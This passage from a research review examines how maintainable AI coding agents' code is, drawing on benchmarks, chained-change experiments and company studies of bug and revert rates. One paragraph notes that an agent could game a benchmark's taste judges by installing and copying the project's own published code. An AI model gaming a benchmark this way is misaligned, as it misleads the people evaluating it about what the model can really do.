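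The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without being told which patches were human, and accepted only 68% of these. METR divides the models' acceptance rates by this human baseline, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were still not good enough to accept. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

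The baseline is uncertain because it rests on so few patches. An approximate 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Within that range, the 34% in the example could become anything from 42% to 62%. The maintainers would still have rejected many patches that passed the tests, but "half" is a rough estimate.

Poor structure was only one reason for rejection. Some patches broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, and the tests had missed these faults. However, METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, and that the progress from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

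Maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this helped the agents. But the agents couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor would, which hurt them because many style problems take only a minute to fix once someone points them out. All five models are also more than a year old, so their rejection rates probably don't apply to the best current ones.

Lu and colleagues turned the maintainers' question into a benchmark. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and decided which conditions a solution must meet. A solution that fails any of these conditions scores zero, even if it works. In June, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so those scores mainly show what models could do in June.

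The warnings that bypassed LOG_WARNING broke one of the essential conditions. Opus 4.8 made a real mistake, but a score of zero seems harsh, since most maintainers would presumably ask for a correction and then accept the patch. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. The company doesn't plan to publish the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check how many of the essential conditions are really essential.

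Agents' code does much better on automated checks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) searched the pull requests of five agents for simple warning signs. It found signs of a possible security problem in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, although Claude Code's rate was 9.5%. Codex left fewer notes marking unfinished work and fewer over-long lines than people did, and most of the other agents did about as well as people. A checker can find such things without understanding the program, but it would not flag the LOG_WARNING patch, because each line is fine on its own.

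### The "tasteful solve rate"

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is meant to automate an experienced engineer's judgement. It has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with brief requests like those a colleague might send. A solution counts towards the basic solve rate if it passes all the functional tests. To count towards the "tasteful solve rate", it must also pass four quality checks: a list of requirements for the task, a check for bloat, a comparison with the project's usual practices, and a comparison with an expert's solution.

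Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, make both comparisons, and the benchmark averages their scores. The criteria include whether the patch is minimal, takes a sensible approach and matches the surrounding code. Any score above 2 out of 5 passes. In Snorkel AI's July 2026 talk on *Senior SWE-Bench*, Henry Ehrenberg, who led the work, compared this to getting better than a D.

At the beginning of October, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, four models shared the top tasteful solve rate of 34.7%. By late November, Opus 5.5 had reached 39.3%. Dividing the tasteful rate by the basic rate gives the share of working solutions that were also good enough:

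| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of working solutions that passed on quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

More than a third of Opus 5.5's working solutions failed a deliberately low quality standard. But the newer models do much better than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so the poor structure of agents' code doesn't look permanent. There were only 100 tasks, so the differences in quality among the four strongest models may well be due to chance.

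Opus 5.5 failed the functional tests on 38.2% of the tasks and failed only on quality on another 22.5%. Most of its failures were therefore failures of the functional tests, so the combined rate of more than 60% doesn't measure how often agents lack taste.

It is harder to know whether the judges are right. Snorkel AI says that it calibrated them against human reviewers, but it doesn't report how often they agree. The judges also compare each patch with one expert's solution, so they may mark down a good design that differs from it. Because of this comparison, an agent that copied the project's own code would probably get excellent marks for taste. GitHub is off limits during the test, but Snorkel AI warns that an agent can install a published package of the same project, unpack it and copy the relevant code.

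Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services to companies that build AI, so low scores are good advertising for it. Snorkel AI (2026) announced the benchmark by claiming that the best models fall short over 75% of the time. The results are still easier to trust than FrontierCode's, because Snorkel's researchers worked with academics at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and anyone can inspect the 50 public tasks. A company choosing an agent could also have its own engineers review a few dozen patches without knowing who wrote them.

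### Does structure matter if agents do the maintaining?

Programmers value tidy code because people have limited memory and patience. An agent can read thousands of lines in a minute, so perhaps tidiness doesn't affect how well it works. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* by making a clean and a messy version of each of six programs, both of which behaved the same. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

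The agent's pass rate was 91.3% on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, which is no real difference. On clean code it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, so they had reason to hope for a bigger effect. That makes the similar pass rates fairly convincing. Cleaning up the code didn't always save tokens. It helped on tasks that involved several parts of a program, but when it had split one long function into many small ones, the agent had more places to read.

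Messy code may also take more work to review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 pull requests written by agents. The agents that reviewed them took more turns on code with low quality scores but didn't make more comments.

Two other studies tested whether agents do worse on code that agents wrote. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. Both the human and the rewritten versions passed the existing tests. Agents then tried to fix the same issue in each version. They did worse on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), by up to 13.1 percentage points.

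Changes to how the code handled errors or invalid input predicted the difference better than branching or code length in the rewritten functions, neither of which explained it. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to a successful fix were 1.83 times as high. Patel and colleagues give examples in which the agent's code supplied a default value where the human code reported an error. Later code may rely on that error, much as the clinic's billing export relied on the hyphens in a date.

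*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 5.6 points between agents building on their own earlier changes and agents building on the developers' changes. The gap disappeared when the agents' earlier code still passed all the earlier tests, which supports the view that broken behaviour matters and structure doesn't. However, code that passes all the earlier tests is probably better built than the rest, so the comparison may leave out the worst-structured code. The study also used sequences of only three changes, in projects with a median of 1,744 lines, where even a bad design may not have time to cause much trouble.

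The argument that structure matters less to agents is therefore partly right. On a single change, an agent seems able to cope with ugly code with a little extra work, and the number of branches in the code doesn't predict well whether it will succeed. The argument is weaker for large, long-lived programs, and for any program that people still have to understand. When Carlini's compiler team got stuck on the Linux kernel, a person had to work out why, which would be impossible if nobody could follow the code.

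Agents might also be able to clean up their own code. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), five models repeatedly reorganised existing code, and most of the improvement in its quality scores came in the first pass. Later passes added code and made its parts more dependent on each other. It therefore looks worthwhile to ask for one clean-up after a large change, but not for more. Better scores also don't prove that the next change will be easier.

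A longer experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take a large program in a tidy and a messy version that pass the same tests, including held-out ones. Agents would make the same hundred changes to each version, and to a third copy that gets a clean-up pass after every ten changes. The researchers would track regressions and cost throughout, then ask engineers to find and repair a fault in each copy. If the messy version still cost only 7–8% more after a hundred changes, and engineers could repair it about as quickly, poor structure would add little expense. If the gap kept widening, a team that accepted messy code because an agent could handle it would pay increasingly more for later changes.

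## Measuring whether agent-written code survives later changes

Researchers have begun running shorter versions of that experiment, with up to 20 changes in a row. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure durability because they test a single change to code that people wrote and then discard the result, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier code.

Two programs can also pass the same tests but need very different amounts of work to change later. Suppose one version of the clinic's program stores the clinic's telephone number in one place, and another repeats it in 12 letter templates. Both versions produce the same letters, but changing the number takes one edit in the first and 12 in the second.

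Testers can measure whether an agent's code survives later changes by having the agent extend it in stages. The agent builds a first version, and the testers run hidden tests on it. A new session, with no memory of the last one, then receives that code and the next requirement. After each stage, the testers run the tests for the new requirement and all the earlier ones. They don't show the agent the results, and the next stage starts from the existing code, whether or not it works.

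### How a small risk adds up

Suppose each change has a 5% chance of breaking something without anyone noticing, and the changes are independent. The chance of at least one unnoticed regression in 20 changes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

After 50 changes it is 92%. Halving the risk to 2.5% per change still leaves a 40% chance over 20 changes.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models attempted each chain eight times. When nothing in the code was broken yet, models failed a new request about 3–6% of the time. At those rates, the formula predicts that between 29% and 54% of chains will finish without a mistake. The measured share ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 56% for Claude Opus 5.5.

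Most of those mistakes were new features that didn't fully work. Regressions were rarer, but 23% of Opus 5.5's attempts and 43% of Kimi K3's had at least one. If each of the 20 changes carried the same risk, the chance of a regression per change was 1.3% for Opus 5.5 and 2.8% for Kimi K3, so the 5% in the example is pessimistic for these models. Even at 1.3%, at least one regression becomes more likely than not after about 53 changes, which a busy team might make in a week.

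### One program in five stages

*SlopCodeBench*, first published in March 2026, was designed to show what happens to the code itself. The later version (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The instructions describe only how the program should behave when run, so the agent has to choose the design.

In one problem, code_search, the agent builds a tool that searches source code:

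1. The tool finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files. A search rule that names no language used to mean Python only, and now means all three languages.
3. It understands the structure of code, so that a pattern such as `print($X)` finds every call to `print` and reports what is inside the brackets.
4. It selects pieces of code by their grammatical type and can fix what it finds.
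5. It supports Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can complete the first stage by treating every file as plain text. The same design works for the second stage with small edits, but the third stage requires the program to parse code. An agent that has mixed its text searching with its file handling will then have to rewrite much of both. In one solution, a function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth stage, with a separate branch for every kind of rule.

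The growth is easier to follow in forge, a command-line program for managing computing resources. The main function in Claude Opus 4.7's solution grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. At first it used a standard library to read the user's options, but by the end it read seven options with its own code, each with one branch for the form `--role admin` and another for `--role=admin`. The 14 branches were nearly identical, but the agent never wrote a shared function for them.

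### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a "mass", based on the cyclomatic complexity explained in the previous section:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

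The main function in forge had a complexity of 13 at the first stage and 92 at the eighth. Its mass rose from about 80 (13 × √38) to about 1,425 (92 × √240).

Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 rules for wasteful code. A line that does both counts once.

The cutoff at 10 makes erosion a rather crude measure. Splitting a function with complexity 12 into two simpler ones can reduce its contribution to zero, even if the program is no easier to follow. The researchers' main conclusions held when they tried other cutoffs and other ways of counting length.

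Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last. No model completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. It passed all the tests for the new requirement at 28.1% of stages, so at almost half of those stages its code failed at least one earlier test.

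By late November 2026, the best score on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard had risen only to 16.3% (32 stages, up from 29), achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Such a small gain is suspicious when models have improved so much elsewhere. Agents are supposed to infer edge cases that the instructions don't state, and some hidden tests may require guesses that a good programmer would also get wrong. Opus 5.5 scored at most 14.3% on SlopCodeBench but completed 84% of the requests in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, where three families of models had to agree that each specification matched its tests. SlopCodeBench's solve rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent fails at a clearly described change.

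### Is human code any better?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks.

| Measure | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The top two rows are fairly good evidence that the agents' code was worse on these measures. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. One of them was Hugging Face's transformers library, which keeps a separate file for each family of models, so it contains a lot of duplicated code. However, the researchers based their rules partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the rules may miss bad habits more typical of people.

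The bottom two rows are harder to interpret. A step for an agent is a whole new feature in a young program. For the human projects, it is the gap between two randomly chosen commits, which could be one small edit or several years of work. A fairer comparison would have had people build some of the same 36 programs from the same instructions.

Newer models also write less verbose code. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity score at its "xhigh" effort setting was 0.16, which is below the human average. However, the leaderboard now lists 341 patterns for wasteful code, so the two figures may not be comparable. Astra's erosion score was still high, at 0.56.

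### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid huge functions, needless checks and other bad habits. The resulting code looked much cleaner. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But its solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and each stage cost 11% more. GPT-5.4's solve rate fell by 1.5 points, and GPT-5.3 Codex's did not change.

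The drop for GPT-5.5 is only 11 stages and may be partly due to chance. The instruction also discouraged "extra defensive checks", so the agent may have left out checks it needed to pass the hidden tests that cover error handling. Either way, the cleaner programs were no easier to extend correctly. For two of the three models, the code started out better but still deteriorated from stage to stage.

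Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next (−0.02). Its correlation with the next stage's cost was 0.17, so badly structured code was slightly more expensive to extend. The program's length was a better predictor of both test results and cost.

In SlopCodeBench, the agents' pass rate for explicitly described features fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. The benchmark can't show whether the agents' own code caused the later failures, because later stages may simply be harder. Separating the two explanations requires running the same task on two versions of the code.

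### The same task on human and agent code

Patel and colleagues made that comparison with their CodeThread method. Agents tried to fix the same issues in human-written code and in code that agents had rewritten, with identical final tests. The rewritten code had to pass the existing tests but fail the tests for the next issue, so that no agent started with the issue already fixed.

On the 406 tasks where all four models could be compared, the agents' issue resolution rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower on average when they started from agent-written code. The gap was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Each model attempted each task only once, and some groups were very small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 6.2 points better on agent-written code in one benchmark, but that is a difference of one task out of 16.

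It is more certain that agents did better overall on the human versions. Across all tasks, an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions in 454 cases. In 64% of those cases it succeeded on the human version, compared with the 50% expected if authorship made no difference.

Pan and colleagues used a more realistic design, SWE-Maintain, with 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents could not retry a failed change, so it stayed in the code. They attempted each later task twice, once on their own earlier code and once on the developers' code. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 of these paired runs.

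The 5.6-point gap from the previous section has a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 7.2. At the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so the later gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points.

They then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's starting code already failed any earlier tests:

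| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved (95% interval) | New task solved and earlier tests passing (developers' code / agent's code) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points (−9.7 to −5.6) | 23.7% / 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points (−4.0 to +1.1) | 54.3% / 56.6% |

About two-thirds of the starting points were already broken, and they account for roughly nine-tenths of the 5.6-point gap.

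One example comes from unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes. The agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as text. Its version split the text into lines and dropped the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. In the next task, the agent had to make another part of the library accept text as well. It found its earlier code, copied the same faulty method and failed again. It solved this second task when it started from the developers' code instead.

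The two-thirds figure mostly doesn't describe old features that agents broke. The systems solved only 14–53% of the first tasks, and in 28% of the broken cases the agent had produced no valid change. Another 26% involved missing or mismatched names, some of which may reflect the developers' choices rather than a fault that users would notice. The gap remained, at 4.4 points, when the researchers counted only cases where the earlier code ran but gave wrong results. A stronger agent would leave fewer broken starting points, but there is no reason to think the remaining ones would do less harm.

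### Why the failures stay in the code

Cuadron and Gupta's chains show how the harm builds up in stronger models. The table gives the success rate for a new request according to how many earlier requests in the chain had failed:

| Model | None failed | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
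| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |

Chains with several failures are probably harder, which would exaggerate the decline. But the same request still failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on broken code than on the developers' code. One mistake therefore raises the chance of the next, so the changes in the 5% example are not independent.

Agents seldom notice these mistakes. They submit their work once their own tests pass, even if those tests miss the fault. *FeatureArc* (2026), a Tencent benchmark with up to ten stages per task, reports that in the stages after a failure, agents left the earlier error unnoticed about 95% of the time. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, so having the same kind of model review the code is a weak safeguard.

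Telling an agent that something is wrong helps modestly. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. The average share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points across models. The repairs also raised the share of chains with regressions by 3 to 9 points. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng et al., 2026) reports that agents told about their failures recovered only 15.4% of failed stages within two correction attempts.

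### Can code pass its tests and still be a worse base?

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents did slightly worse on agent code that had passed all its tests than on human code. The difference was 0.6 points for Opus 5.5, 3.6 points for Opus 5, and less than 4 points for every model. Patel and colleagues also found a gap when all the starting code passed the existing tests, but Pan and colleagues found no clear gap under that condition.

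These results are closer than they look. Pan and colleagues' interval includes a disadvantage of up to 4 points on the new task. Patel and colleagues also used models from 2025 and generally larger projects, which could have widened their gap. Behaviour that no existing test covers most likely explains the rest of the difference. A judge model traced about a fifth of the failures on agent code to changes in how that code checked its input or handled errors. Most of the other failures are unexplained.

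SWE-Maintain includes a case of this kind. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The library's developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed two rounds of tests. When code from later in the project's history used `xrange` again, the agent's version crashed. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since the people who wrote the later code were working from the developers' version. But developers on real projects also rely on behavior that no tests cover.

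None of the studies found that ordinary measures of messy code explain the failures. Pan and colleagues checked six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and none predicted when those changes would cause the next task to fail. Simpler code was associated with some extra successes, but that finding is based on 53 cases. The results fit those of Trivedi and Schmitt, whose agent succeeded equally often on clean and messy code but used fewer tokens on the clean version.

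So messy structure mainly makes later changes take more work, at least over the first few changes, while broken behaviour makes them fail. A program can easily have one problem without the other. For example, tidying the unidiff function would not have stopped it from dropping the line endings.

### Years of use and changing teams

The longest of these chains has 20 requests, and a program in daily use may receive that many changes in a few days. Poor structure might not become a serious obstacle until after hundreds of changes, when the functions are far larger than any in these experiments. Cuadron and Gupta also froze each program's outside libraries. In real projects those libraries change every few months, and someone has to adapt the program.

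Requirements rarely contradicted each other either, so Pan and colleagues had to retire old tests in only six of their 300 tasks. Over several years, a team often changes its mind about what a program should do. When an old test then fails, an agent has to work out whether the code or the test is out of date.

The studies also didn't test how well people can build on agent-written code. Patel and colleagues considered doing so, but they would have needed to recruit a large number of programmers. In SWE-Maintain, each agent inherited only its own work. Nobody tested what happens when the engineer who gave the instructions leaves, or when a company switches to another model halfway through a project. Messy code may matter much more in those situations, because a newcomer has to understand it.

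Hiding the tests has the opposite effect. An agent in these experiments can't run the checks that its earlier work failed, whereas a team normally keeps its tests with the code. The measured failure rates are therefore most relevant to behaviour that a team has not tested.

### Different remedies

The remedy for broken behaviour is to run every earlier test after each change and repair any failures before continuing. Each new feature also needs tests that remain in the project, including tests of invalid input and error messages, because Patel and colleagues found the clearest differences there. If these tests caught four out of five regressions in the earlier example, the risk of an unnoticed regression would fall from 5% to 1% per change, and from 64% to 18% over 20 changes.

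Pan and colleagues conclude that teams don't need to review agents' code for style to protect later maintenance. Their data support this for a short series of changes made by agents. A team that expects people to read the code, or expects to keep it for years, still has good reason to ask for clean code and to schedule occasional clean-ups. Each clean-up should start from a version that passes all its tests, because a clean-up is a large change and can introduce regressions.

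## Measuring bug rates where AI writes much of the code

In the previous section's experiments, researchers could count accumulated regressions exactly because they ran hidden tests after every change. A company learns of a bug only when a reviewer, a user or a monitoring tool detects it. To calculate a bug rate, the company then has to decide what to divide the number of known bugs by.

Suppose a team makes 100 changes of 100 lines each in the month before it adopts a coding agent, and those changes cause 5 bugs. In a later month it makes 200 changes of 150 lines each, which cause 12 bugs.

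| Measure | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total bugs | 5 | 12 | +140% |
| Bugs per change | 0.05 | 0.06 | +20% |
| Bugs per thousand lines | 0.5 | 0.4 | −20% |

All three figures are correct. The total matters most to support staff, who now get 12 complaints instead of 5. Bugs per change is more useful to a reviewer deciding how carefully to read the next change.

Bugs per thousand lines is the easiest figure to misuse, because an agent can lower it by writing more lines for the same job. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. If bugs rose tenfold over the same period, bugs per line would still fall by 78%. Bun's 19 known regressions also look negligible when divided by a million lines, but some broke users' projects.

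A team can also divide its bug count by the amount of work it finished. If the team in this example completed ten features in each month, its bugs per feature rose by 140%. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes counting a change as useful output only after it has passed review, testing, security checks and deployment.

The measured bug rate also depends on when counting starts. In a codebase written entirely by AI, *Between the Commits* (2026) found that 15 of 105 rounds of code generation (14.3%) introduced coding errors that were fixed before any commit. A count based on the project's commit history would miss all 15. People also fix mistakes before committing, but there seems to be no comparable figure for them.

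The team's increase from 0.05 to 0.06 bugs per change could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 8,100 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Few teams make that many changes in a reasonable time, so the useful evidence comes from very large companies and studies that combine many projects.

### More code, but little more finished work

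The largest study of companies is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. It analysed about 300 million work events, such as code changes, tasks and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work.

Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences. If the amount of code rose by 40% at firms that adopted agents and by 10% at similar firms that hadn't yet adopted them, they would attribute only the extra 30 percentage points to the agents. This works if the amount of code would have grown at the same rate in both groups without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilots take.

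After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks and larger projects that firms closed in Jira, a work-tracking program, also rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks had not become bigger, judging by a model that predicts how long each would take an engineer.

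Much of the extra effort went into code review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's summary of the paper, which gives a 49% increase in review time and a 35% increase in comments per pull request. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, puts the increase at 12 percentage points, from 13%. Because there are also more pull requests, reviewers would now send back about 31 for every 13 they used to.

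Counting pull requests that need changes doesn't measure bugs in released software, because the reason for a change may be a serious fault or just a name the reviewer disliked. The rise could also come from stricter reviewing. Pipeline Mag cites a junior engineer from the study whose company began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after outages. Pull requests did not get noticeably bigger, so size is an unlikely explanation, but the averages can't distinguish the effect of worse drafts from that of stricter rules.

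In a preliminary version of the study, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. The review figures in the August version are a good reason to be less confident of this conclusion.

Other data measure output somewhat better. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that autonomous agents raised commits by 180%. According to *Beyond Code Generation*, the increase was 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Pipeline Mag cites a version with over 500,000 developers, in which commits rose by 240% and releases by the same 30%.

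If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, each release contains about 2.2 times as many commits. Bugs per commit would have to fall by more than half to keep bugs per release steady. If they fell by only a third, each release would contain more bugs than before, even though the rate per commit had improved.

### Projects that adopted Cursor or coding agents

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers followed open-source projects before and after they adopted AI tools, and compared them with similar projects that had not adopted them. The tools in both studies are now old.

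*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 others. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and made it the default the following February, so many of these projects began with a more limited tool. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for suspicious code without running it, rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%, and both increases lasted.

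*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied nearly the same method to agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Most of the projects adopted the agents in spring or summer 2025, and the data end that November.

| Average change after adoption | Agents were the first AI tool (401 projects) | Project already used an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
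| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

More code brings more complexity and more warnings, which could explain much of the first column. It can't explain the second, where complexity rose by 43% although the projects added no more lines than before. However, there were only 73 comparison projects, and complexity in the second group was already significantly above theirs two months before the projects started using agents, so some of the difference probably existed already.

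Neither study counted bugs. A warning may point to something harmless, and in experiments described earlier, an agent could work on complex code almost as successfully as on simple code. The Cursor study by He and colleagues does provide evidence that complexity and warnings slowed the projects down later, which would help explain why the early gain in speed vanished. Such a slowdown would matter even if users never saw a fault.

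### How often people fix or undo agents' code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, come closer to counting bugs. They tracked individual lines of code in 182 active open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' commits by their signatures, then checked whether a later commit changed or deleted each line and whether that commit was meant to fix a bug.

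Later commits changed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate (95% confidence interval 6% to 116%). Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. This is one of the fairest comparisons available because it compares code in the same project and the same kind of file.

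The interval is wide, so the true difference could be trivial or more than twofold. A line changed by a bug fix may not have been faulty, because a programmer who corrects one line sometimes rewrites the 30 around it. Agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines. If agents rewrite more than they need to when they fix a bug, agents' code would have a higher measured rate without containing more bugs. An error in the other direction is also likely, since some of the "human" commits must contain unlabelled AI-written code, which would hide part of any difference.

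Security scanners found 14% more problems per line in agents' commits, and 51% more severe ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found fewer warning signs in agents' work, but it used a simpler search, counted them per pull request, and covered changes only up to July 2025.

That study also measured how often projects reverted (undid) a pull request within 90 days of merging it. They reverted 11.5% of people's pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. The combined rate for all five agents was 7.7%, a third below the human rate, but it mostly reflects Codex, which produced about three-quarters of the agents' pull requests.

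Even the Codex result is less impressive than it looks. The human changes came from 810 projects, and well over half of the agents' changes came from other projects, which may revert code less often for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. The search for reverts also counted commits that had a revert-style message and touched the pull request's main file, so it may have included some that undid a different change to that file.

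*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a much larger study, seems to contradict Xia and Miller. It searched 180 million repositories and looked at over 60 million commits in which people fixed bugs, checking whether the previous commit to the same file came from an agent. For each of the three agents tested, this was less common than the agent's share of commits would predict. The paper treats this as evidence that AI commits do not systematically introduce more defects.

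But the method counts only fixes made by people. Suppose agents and people each make half of a project's commits and each cause 10 bugs. Agents fix five of their own bugs and one of the people's, and people fix the other 14. Only five of those 14 fixes, or 36%, follow an agent's commit, although agents caused half of the bugs. Xia and Miller found that agents make close to half of the fixes to their own code, so leaving out those fixes could account for much of the apparent advantage. The smaller study is more convincing here because it counts fixes by both agents and people.

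### A company where AI wrote nine changes in ten

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of doubling the pull requests they merged. The developers used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code, with no limit on spending. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

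The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Under their strictest assumptions, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. They can't say how much of the rest AI caused.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier work (reverts) declined slightly. The researchers also estimated that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, pull requests per developer rose by 80% and reverts per developer by 40%. Reverts per pull request therefore fell by about 22%.

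Pull requests that fixed bugs rose faster still, to 2.6 times their earlier number. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones, but the researchers had no bug tracker with which to determine which. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that this test is weak because they couldn't match each fix to the code it repaired.

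This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that quality held steady, because people were checking the code less closely. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reverts count only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo, so an undiscovered billing error, for example, would not affect any figure in the study.

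### Can people maintain AI-assisted code?

Few controlled experiments have tested this, and their results are mixed. He and Agarwal's study of the company cites *Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2026), which found no loss of maintainability when developers extended code that others had written with AI assistance. The study also cites *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it.

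These findings are compatible. Everyone who extended code in the first experiment was working on code someone else had written, so they all had to learn it from scratch. AI assistance might leave code as readable as before while its original developer knows less about it. A company would then notice little difference when a newcomer took over the code, but more when the original developer had to fix an urgent fault.

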